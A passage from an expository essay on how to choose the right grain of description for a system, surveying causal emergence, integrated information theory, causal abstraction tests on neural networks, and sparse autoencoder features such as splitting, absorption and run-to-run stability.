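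Researchers have proposed several repairs. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) recommends setting the coarse state and leaving the fine states as random as that allows, and it warns that a badly chosen intervention may tell us more about itself than about the system. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), some later versions of the theory also require coarse states to predict fine ones to a prescribed accuracy, which someone has to prescribe. (The related idea of causal abstraction, which tests a coarse description against interventions on the finer workings, has become important in research on neural networks.)

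### Too many candidates

Finding the highest score means comparing every way of grouping the states. Four states allow 15 groupings. Three on/off switches have eight states between them, which allow 4,140 groupings (Jansma and Hoel, 2025, *Engineering Emergence*). Four switches have 16 states, which allow more than 10 billion. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) points out that cause and effect need not have the same grain, which adds still more combinations to compare. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as merging states step by step and keeping the mergers that help most. With such shortcuts, Jansma and Hoel handled up to 40 states, assuming they knew every transition probability.

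A formula also can't pick out a grain that isn't among the candidates it compares. If the candidates are all ways of merging states at a single moment, none of them is a process that lasts twenty steps.

### Finding a glider

Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, used a wider set of candidates. One of his test cases was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are on now, or if it is on now and exactly two of its neighbours are. A pattern called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, although no cell moves. It consists of different cells at different times, so it is more like a process than an object.

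Balduzzi's smallest items are single cells at single times. A coarse-graining sorts these into units, each of which it treats as one thing; a channel, which carries influence between units but doesn't appear in the description; and a ground, which fixes the starting conditions. Units can therefore extend over time as well as space.

In one test, the first unit was a 3 × 3 square that contained a glider at the last step. The second was a 3 × 3 square 20 steps earlier, and Balduzzi tried it at many positions on the grid. He scored each position by how sharply the final pattern narrowed down what could have come before:

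$$ei = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible inputs}}{\text{number that lead to this output}}$$

For example, if 512 inputs are possible and only 4 lead to the observed output, the score is 7 bits. The score was highest when the earlier square lay on the glider's path, and zero when the square was too near or too far to affect the outcome.

Balduzzi also grouped together patterns that had the same effect on the later square. A 3 × 3 square has 512 possible patterns, but as the squares got further apart, the number of groups fell to five. Four were the phases of a glider, and the fifth contained every pattern that never reached the later square. This grouping picked out the glider's phases without anyone having to define them first.

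Hoel's score averages over every state a system could be in, so it rates a general description. Balduzzi's depends on one particular outcome, which makes it more relevant to the token question of which earlier events belong with this glider. He used another measure, excess information, to test whether several parts form a unit. It is the score of the whole minus the summed scores of its parts, with the whole divided in the way that makes this difference smallest. It distinguishes gliders from blank patches of grid, whose cells mostly duplicate each other's information.

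The test is less impressive as a way to discover processes from scratch. Balduzzi's procedure allows any division into units, channel and ground, but he only varied the position of a square already the size of a glider. He showed that the score can trace a process once someone knows roughly what to look for.

### One winner

Integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's theory of consciousness, needs a formula that sets every boundary at once. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that an experience has definite limits. What a person sees includes the whole visual field, not just its left half, and doesn't extend behind the head. They infer that the physical system underlying the experience must also have definite limits, including a definite set of units and a definite grain for those units, their states and the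 time between updates.

To find that system, they calculate a quantity called integrated information, written $\varphi$:

1. Take a candidate set of units and hold everything outside it fixed.
2. Find the cause and the effect within the set that its current state specifies most strongly.
3. Cut the set in the way that weakens this cause and effect least. The amount lost is $\varphi$, and if the losses for the cause and the effect differ, the smaller one counts.
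4. Compare every candidate that shares units with this one, and keep only the candidate with the highest $\varphi$.

In their example, with units a, B and C, the pair aB scores 0.17, all three together score 0.13, and a alone scores 0.06. The pair scores highest, so under the theory the other two don't exist as systems in their own right. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) applies the same rule to grain. A unit may be a group of smaller units that updates over a longer interval, as long as it meets the theory's requirements. If that grain scores highest, the theory excludes the finer grains that overlap with it.

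Ranking the candidates and keeping them all would be less drastic. Albantakis and colleagues reject this on the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". They argue that if having the highest $\varphi$ is the reason to say that aB exists as one thing, it is also a reason to deny this of anything that overlaps with aB. But the reason could instead be that aB's $\varphi$ is merely high, and then a runner-up with a fairly high $\varphi$ would also have some claim to exist as one thing. Keeping only the top candidate is more attractive for consciousness, where it prevents one brain from having many overlapping minds.

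Outside the study of consciousness, there is little reason to accept it. The opening of a sodium gate is part of the firing of a nerve cell, and Pemberton's view that a part and its whole can both be genuine units seems right here. The measure also requires influence to run both ways. In the language model that copies "Voss", the previous-token head affects the induction head within a forward pass, but not the reverse. Cutting influence in that reverse direction therefore changes nothing, so $\varphi$ for the pair is zero. The two heads carry out a process together but aren't a system in IIT's sense, and the same is true of most production lines.

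### Letting several grains count

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that the original theory of causal emergence had a similar fault. It picked a single scale, although a computer, for instance, has circuits, machine code and an operating system, all of which seem to matter. The revised theory drops the factor $\log_2 n$ and scores a description by determinism minus degeneracy alone. It then follows a path from the finest description to coarser ones and credits each with whatever it adds. For the four-state system, one such path gives these results:

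| Description | Score | Added |
|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 merged | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Jansma and Hoel extended this to every path at once, crediting a description only with its gain over the best of the finer descriptions beneath it. In a system with one source state, two states that cycle and two sink states, only 5 of the 52 groupings added anything, and the largest gain came from the obvious division into source, cycle and sink. They also built systems in which just one coarse grain contributes. This is a real improvement, because we can now calculate how many right grains a system has without assuming that there is only one or that all grains are equally good.

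The answers are not always believable, though. In the four-state system, states 1, 2 and 3 behave identically, yet merging just two of them earns credit, and each pair earns the same amount. Five of the 15 groupings contribute, including the finest description, and four of those five separate states that behave identically.

Hoel also argues that the new theory can detect causal emergence without equal odds at each scale. That is true here, since merging states 1 to 3 still raises the score from 0.41 to 0.81 with Aaronson's matching odds. But both descriptions contain the same 0.81 bits, and the score rises only because the formula divides those bits by $\log_2 n$, which is 2 for the fine description and 1 for the coarse one. The score measures how fully a description uses the distinctions it makes, so a description with fewer distinctions needs less information to reach a given score. Hoel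 says researchers who want one detailed scale can put the size factor back in, but they then have to decide how much weight to give it.

### What has to come before the formula

Two papers from 2026 are unusually clear about which choices a formula can make. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, defend the view that if consciousness depends on computation, it depends on computations that a system carries out because of its own organisation, however anyone describes it. They separate three choices:

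- **Labels.** An observer can read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices, and nothing in the circuit makes either reading correct.
- **Partition.** A researcher has to decide where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider. Theory guides these decisions and experiments can count against them.
- **Grain.** Once the partition, the interventions and a criterion such as maximum effective information are in place, the system's dynamics determine the grain, and everyone should get the same answer.

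This is a good reply to people who say that any choice of grain is just labelling. Unlike a label, a partition can be wrong about how a circuit behaves, because it may predict effects that interventions fail to produce. However, two partitions can both predict correctly. Ma and Kanai admit that evidence does less to constrain the choice between single neurons and populations of neurons. That choice is itself about how finely to divide the brain, so part of the grain problem comes up before the formula can be applied.

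They also leave the criterion open. Different criteria can select different grains in the same system, and Ma and Kanai say the choice depends on what one thinks consciousness is. Someone studying digestion or copying would need another basis for choosing a criterion.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, consider a criterion that involves no score. It merges two states, $x$ and $y$, if and only if they would lead to the same outputs whatever inputs came next:

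$$x \sim y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad b_x(w) = b_y(w) \text{ for every input sequence } w$$

Here $b_x(w)$ is the output the system gives if it starts in $x$ and receives the inputs $w$. This formula avoids arguments about probabilities and doesn't force rival grains to compete. But the result depends on what counts as an output. If only the final answers count, a machine that multiplies by looking up a table has the same structure as one that multiplies by repeated addition. Kanai and Ma think a theory of consciousness should be able to distinguish such machines, so they add interventions on internal parts and readings from them. The theory then has to specify which interventions and readings to include. If we include a reading of every internal detail, no two distinguishable states merge, so the formula always picks the finest grain.

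The choice of grain can greatly change an estimate of how likely an AI system is to be conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a user's confidence in different theories of consciousness. They sorted the theories by the grain of description at which each locates consciousness, from outward behaviour to the organisation of a living body in its environment. For current language models, the estimates ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, though they don't offer this as a range of plausible probabilities. They found that the result depended as much on which grain a user thought was critical as on how the user read the evidence.

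## When is a coarse description true of a network's finer workings?

Researchers who study neural networks often want to know whether one proposed description is true, rather than to rank every possible grain. Someone might propose that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. The network itself consists of many multiplications and sums, and no neuron is labelled "first two numbers added". Causal abstraction is the most developed account of what would make such a description true of the network.

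### Intervening first or coarse-graining first

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the proposed description as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. In the network's model, the variables are the activities of single neurons. The description of the addition needs only five variables: three inputs, a partial sum and an answer. To intervene on a variable, we replace its rule with a fixed value and let everything downstream run as usual.

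We also need a map between the two models. In the strict version, constructive abstraction, each coarse variable gets its own group of neurons, and a rule converts the activity of that group into a value of the coarse variable. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. The description is true of the network under this map if intervening and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining and then intervening:

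$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left, we make a change $i$ to the fine model $L$, run it, and use the map $\tau$ to translate the outcome into coarse terms. On the right, we translate the change into $\omega(i)$ and then run the coarse model $H$ with it. The two sides must agree for every change that the map can translate. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that we can't tell from this agreement where in the network each coarse variable is. That information comes from the groups of neurons.

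This condition avoids two earlier difficulties. If two changes to the neurons count as the same coarse change, they must have the same coarse effects, which rules out variables like total cholesterol, whose effect could depend on the mixture. And because changing a coarse variable just means changing its group of neurons, it doesn't matter that nobody can intervene on a whole without directly changing its parts.

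### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then S + z, and that a particular group of neurons contains S. The test is an interchange intervention, which swaps activity between two runs:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
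2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity of the S group.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the S group with the recorded activity.

In the coarse model, S is now 4 + 5 = 9 and z is still 3, so the hypothesis predicts 12. Because the activity is taken from another run, the experimenter doesn't have to know how the neurons encode 9.

If the network still answers 6, this swap gives no sign that the answer depends on the group. If it answers 15, the group seems to contain the total of all three numbers. An answer of 12 is what the hypothesis predicts, but this one result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping in any two of them adds 6. A less regular second input separates the possibilities:

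| What the group contains | Answer after swapping from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after swapping from (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the answer depends on | 6 | 6 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs, which removes the ambiguity. They also require the neurons that are supposed to contain z to pass the same test. If everything matches, the S group acts as the partial sum of x and y, and the later calculation adds z to it.

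A mismatch is less conclusive than a match, because the network may never compute x + y or may compute it in another group of neurons. Researchers therefore try many groups before giving up on a hypothesis. Most real results are partial matches, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that come out as predicted.

### Several grains can pass at once

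Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. They had trained it to add three numbers from 1 to 10, x, y and z, without error. Up to layer 4, the hypothesis that the three numbers were still separate did well. By layer 11, only the hypothesis that the model had already added all three passed. In between, each hypothesis about a partial sum was right for some swaps and wrong for others. The best of these was that the model had added x and y, probably because it processes its input from left to right and can't use z while it is processing y.

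One description, that the model adds all three numbers in a single step, passed perfectly at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial because it doesn't specify what happens between the inputs and the answer, but it is still true. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues showed that any constructive abstraction breaks down into three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. Leaving S out of the two-step description gives the one-step description, so whenever the two-step description is true of a network, the one-step description is too.

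This helps with counting processes because it separates composition from coarse-graining. Computing S is one part of the adding, since the answer can change with z while S stays the same. The one-step and two-step descriptions are both coarse-grainings of the network, because the activity of all the neurons determines both S and the answer. So a true one-step description doesn't rule out the two steps.

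We can use causal abstraction to test whether a proposed grain is admissible, but not to choose among the admissible ones. Williams and colleagues see this as a strength, because descriptions at different levels can then serve different explanatory goals. We therefore need a score like effective information only if we want to rank the admissible descriptions.

Rival descriptions, such as "x + y first" and "y + z first", are harder to accept together than nested ones. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that a network may follow one description for some inputs and another for the rest. They tested this on a second task, evaluating logical formulas with 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect accuracy, a single hypothesis covered at most about half the inputs, while some combinations covered 75% or 88%. Part of this gain was to be expected, because they assigned inputs to hypotheses after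 seeing which swaps worked. But if the finding holds up, the network carries out more than one type of process on what looks like a single task.

### When no neuron contains the partial sum

Trained networks tend to spread information over many neurons, each of which helps to encode several things. Suppose a layer has just two neurons:

$$h_1 = x + y + z \qquad h_2 = x + y - z$$

The network's answer is $h_1$. Neither neuron's activity equals x + y, but the average of the two does, and half their difference is z. For (1, 2, 3) the activities are 6 and 0, so the average and half the difference are both 3. For (4, 5, 6) the average is 9. If we change the first input's average to 9, keep its difference the same and convert back, the activities become 12 and 6. The network's answer is then 12, as the two-step hypothesis predicts, and the same swap works for any pair of inputs.

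Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this change of variables a translation. It loses no detail, because we can convert back. It therefore isn't a coarse-graining, but it changes which quantities we can group. Researchers use distributed alignment search, which adjusts a rotation of a layer's activity until as many swaps as possible come out as predicted.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained on a task that psychologists have also given to children and chimpanzees. Each trial presents two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match, such as a circle with a circle and a star with a star, or if both are mismatched. The obvious algorithm is to judge whether each pair matches and then compare the two judgements. No grouping of the network's neurons fitted this algorithm, but a grouping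 made after rotating the space of neuron activations did.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Nothing in the definition limits translations to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation may be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

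- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

These are mild conditions. The second means that each layer's activity identifies the input completely, so a complicated enough translation can compute from it whatever the algorithm would have computed. The third means that, after a swap, the translation can always convert back to some pattern of activity that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The translation then performs the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

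Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such translations. They compared three options: no translation, so that each variable had to match a set of neurons; a rotation; and a non-linear translation, computed by a small neural network that can run backwards. In networks trained on the matching-pairs task, rotations gave much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier layers, which would normally suggest that the judgements about each pair are easiest to find in the early layers. With non-linear translations, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Non-linear translations even reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

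Sutter and colleagues found starker results in language models. They tested several sizes of Pythia, a family of models built for research, on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out whether the names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and then picks the name that hasn't been repeated. Only the larger models learned the task. With a non-linear translation, though, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. These untrained models can't do the task, so they don't meet the fifth condition, and in practice the problem extends to cases the theorem doesn't cover.

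Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem when they argued that almost any object runs almost any program if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but the theorem shows that meeting it isn't enough.

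### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. As one Pythia model trained, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while an eight-layer non-linear translation was nearly perfect from the start. But the restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that some don't. The test may therefore miss real variables with the restriction and can find variables that aren't there without it, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

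Linear translations can also mislead. In the two-neuron network above, the first neuron already contains the total, and the answer is a copy of it. Deleting the second neuron would not change any answer, so the network adds all three numbers at once, but it still passes the test for adding x and y first. The swap succeeds because it takes information from a neuron that doesn't affect the answer and uses it to change the one that does. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with the same structure, and acknowledge that many people would deny that it really follows the two-step algorithm.

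Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found similar cases in real language models. In one, they looked for an implausible variable that would make a verb singular if its subject is masculine and plural if it is feminine ("the man is", "the woman are"). The model doesn't write like this, but one direction in its activity separates the genders and another controls the verb. A linear translation connected the two, so swapping the supposed variable changed the verb.

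Their other case is more worrying because the variable was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might well have a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find it, but a slightly more flexible translation, a rotation plus a linear adjustment of two dimensions, seemed to succeed. When the researchers ablated those two dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model can evidently add without them. This is good evidence that the "carry" was an artefact of the translation, though it isn't conclusive, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a loss. Rotations alone can fail in the same way, although the conditions under which they must fail are stricter.

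Ablation is therefore a sensible extra check. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend a broader one. Because several accounts of what a component does may fit the same effect, they argue that researchers should say in advance which other quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave alone. They would also treat the choice of grain as a hypothesis and test it against finer and coarser alternatives.

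Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that a network implements any algorithm that a translation can match to it, because the match lets us control the network in the algorithm's terms. But a contrived match lacks explanatory value, they argue, because it needn't help us predict what the network will do next. If a child solves the matching-pairs task with shapes and faces by judging each pair, we expect her to cope when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm that explains her success should support that prediction.

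The language-model results fit this reply. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so the seemingly perfect match depended partly on the names used in training. Generalisation is probably the best single test, because it doesn't require us to know in advance how a network encodes information. But we still have to decide which new inputs belong to the same task. For example, we can count a failure on arrows against the algorithm only if we judge that comparing arrows and comparing faces are the same type of process.

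### Counting the explanations that pass

Even without any translation, a network can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

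Starting with algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler logical operations and searched for sets of neurons that matched each step. They found 159 mappings for which every swap came out as predicted, including at least one for each algorithm. Starting with circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 further explanations.

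The larger number is less worrying than it seems because it comes from checking that each neuron's activity is consistent with some logic gate, not from swaps. Both totals also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that a fine model and a coarse one can be aligned in more than one way, and that some of these alignments may differ only in which neurons they include. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps are competing explanations, and the swaps couldn't rule out either.

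As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would help much, since it would mean rejecting a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more neuron. They also point out that the usual tests are weaker than full causal abstraction, which requires researchers to account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out.

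When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as gates were added, up to about four. XOR has only four possible inputs, so testing on XOR alone gives few chances to distinguish one algorithm from another, and a network with spare neurons can contain several sets of neurons that fit.

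## Do learned features give a network a natural set of parts?

In causal abstraction, researchers start with a guess about what a network computes and then look for neurons that fit it. Many researchers instead start by using a learning algorithm to divide a network's activity into parts, then try to work out what each part stands for. If the algorithm always produced the same parts, nobody would have to choose a grain.

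Neurons make poor units because the several things that one neuron helps to encode may be as unrelated as legal citations and Korean text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the usual explanation, which is that a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons, and these directions overlap slightly. Researchers call the patterns features. (As Williams and colleagues point out, they also use "feature" for whatever a pattern stands for, such as Korean text. Here it means the pattern.)

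### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that describes the activity of one layer as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the standard form. The encoder takes the layer's activity $x$ and calculates how strongly each feature is active:

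$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activity:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ replaces negative strengths with zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the constants $W$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

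The first term measures how far the rebuilt activity is from the original. The second is a penalty that rises with the features' activity, for example with the sum of their strengths.

Researchers have to choose the two settings that fix the grain. Dictionary size is the number of features available, and sparsity is how few of them are active at once. Raising $\lambda$ makes fewer features active. In a popular version called TopK, the researcher picks $k$ and the autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

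We can't use the loss to choose the dictionary size. Leask and colleagues used eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 small. Going from 768 features to 1,536 reduced the average squared error from 2.72 to 2.22. Larger dictionaries generally have smaller errors, so choosing the one with the smallest error would usually mean choosing the largest one available.

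### Splitting and absorption

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature that was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of characters. A larger dictionary of features had three in its place, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it is an example of the type grain problem, because the small dictionary has one broad type where the large one has three subtypes, and both descriptions of the text are correct. Chanin and colleagues, who found separate features for capital and lower-case L, think such splits can be harmless, since the broad type is more useful in some cases and the narrow ones in others.

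Feature absorption is more troublesome. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature, 6510, that seems to represent "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. The researchers had the model name the first letter of "short" while they ablated features, and ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. That effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of feature 1085's direction that lies along "starts with S". So the feature for "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

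This happens because one combined feature incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Suppose the network represents "short" as $s + t$, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S", $t$ is the direction for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular and of length 1. An autoencoder could use two features, each with strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, or a single feature of length 1 along $s + t$, with strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both rebuild the activity perfectly, so training favours the single feature. The "starts with S" feature is still needed for "sun" and "sand", but it has to be inactive on "short", because otherwise the rebuilt activity would contain $s$ twice.

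Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them all. When the second occurred only alongside the first, the second absorbed the first, and the other two were unaffected. Absorption also appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger or sparser dictionaries.

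Splitting replaces a kind with its subkinds, but absorption produces "starts with S, except for 'short'", which isn't a sensible kind at any grain. Someone who ablated feature 6510 and saw no change on "short" might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the word's first letter. The loss, like Hoel's effective information, is a formula that helps to pick a grain, but it measures accuracy and brevity, not whether the network treats two cases alike.

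### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members can't be divided further. They tested completeness by "stitching", which moves a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the rebuilt activity gets closer to the original, the feature has added new information. If it gets further away, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, which is now included twice.

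There were too many combinations to test, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut. It is 1 for two features that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. For GPT-2, they classed a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new compared with the smallest. One of these is active on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to its nearest counterparts is only about 0.3.

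The remaining features could replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues moved in stages from 768 features to 12,288 by adding the new features and swapping in the rest. On average, both kinds of step made the rebuilt activity more accurate. A small dictionary therefore leaves out some of what a large one captures, rather than only coarse-graining it.

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so only one is active. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its "blue square" feature isn't atomic because it combines a colour and a shape.

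To find out whether real features divide in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It learned to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from an average of about four directions, drawn from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. As a check, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's basic directions and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

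### Subkinds and ingredients

Splitting the base64 feature gives narrower features that apply to different characters, whereas taking the Einstein feature apart gives broader features that apply together. A digit in base64 is a kind of base64 character, while "scientist" is a broader category that includes Einstein.

The scientist direction is part of the Einstein direction, much as a movement east is part of a movement north-east, but the things these directions stand for are related as a broader kind and a narrower one. A larger dictionary can contain both subkinds and combinations of a smaller dictionary's features, and you can't tell from the number of features how many are of each sort.

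The evidence that features divide is good, but the particular divisions are less secure. The basic directions account for only 55% of the variance in the features. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, who was also a famous German physicist. The quiz was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features. Writing a direction as a sum also doesn't show that the network uses the parts separately. Showing that would require interventions on each part. Finally, researchers have to choose a dictionary size and sparsity for the second autoencoder, so its 2,304 units are no more canonical than the original 49,152.

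### Training several dictionaries at once

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to keep the broad features and the narrow ones. Their autoencoders contain dictionaries nested like Russian dolls. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activity by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The main part of the loss adds up the errors at every size:

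$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features. If a general feature among the first 2,048 were inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary would have a larger error there, because the later features can't help it.

Bussmann and colleagues show the difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" had its own feature, and the feature for female words was not active on it. A nested dictionary of 25,000 had a feature for Lily as well as one for female names in general. In Gemma, with 40 features active on average, the nested version had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, against 0.49 for a standard autoencoder, but it explained 70% of the variance in the activity instead of 72%.

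This is an improvement, and it fits the earlier finding that nested descriptions of a network can all be true at once. But researchers still choose the number of levels and the size of the dictionary at each level. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or degrees of sparsity.

Another reply is to stop looking for canonical units. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. Williams and colleagues think feature splitting seems like a fault only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition. This reply is convincing for base64, where each dictionary describes genuine kinds, but less so for absorption, because a feature that leaves out "short" for no reason to do with spelling is a bad guide to how the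 model spells, whatever the researcher's purpose.

### Do other training runs find the same features?

Autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same model, Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this more finely by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and they differed only in their starting values. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point,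 and around 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The result depends on both of the settings that fix the grain. With 32 features active at a time, 62% were stable, and with 80 active, 50% were. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a steeper drop in a small model, Pythia-70M, using three runs and counting a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the others. The stable share was 64% with 64 features active, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. (In the last case most features were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.)

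Dictionary size has no such consistent effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased it from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a layer of Pythia-160M.

Stability is worth checking because the share of stable features fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, although automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. But a stable feature isn't necessarily a natural part. Every run minimises the same loss, and absorption lowers that loss, so several runs may well produce the same "starts with S" feature with the same gap. Greater sparsity seems to make features more stable, but it also makes absorption more common.

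Unstable features individually had little effect on the model's predictions, and many responded to fragments of words. But together they occupied much the same region of the space of possible activity in every run, so they are not just noise. Different runs can describe the same region using different directions, just as two surveyors can map the same field using axes at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. In such cases the plane is a better unit than any single direction in it. Hu and colleagues cite the result as evidence that an explanation can be stable at one level and unstable at the level below.

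Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear in other runs, where their matches were usually active on the same text. They had expected isolated features to be the most stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in how to place the directions. Their finding means that instability can't always come from having too many similar directions to choose from.

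### Units with a role and a filler

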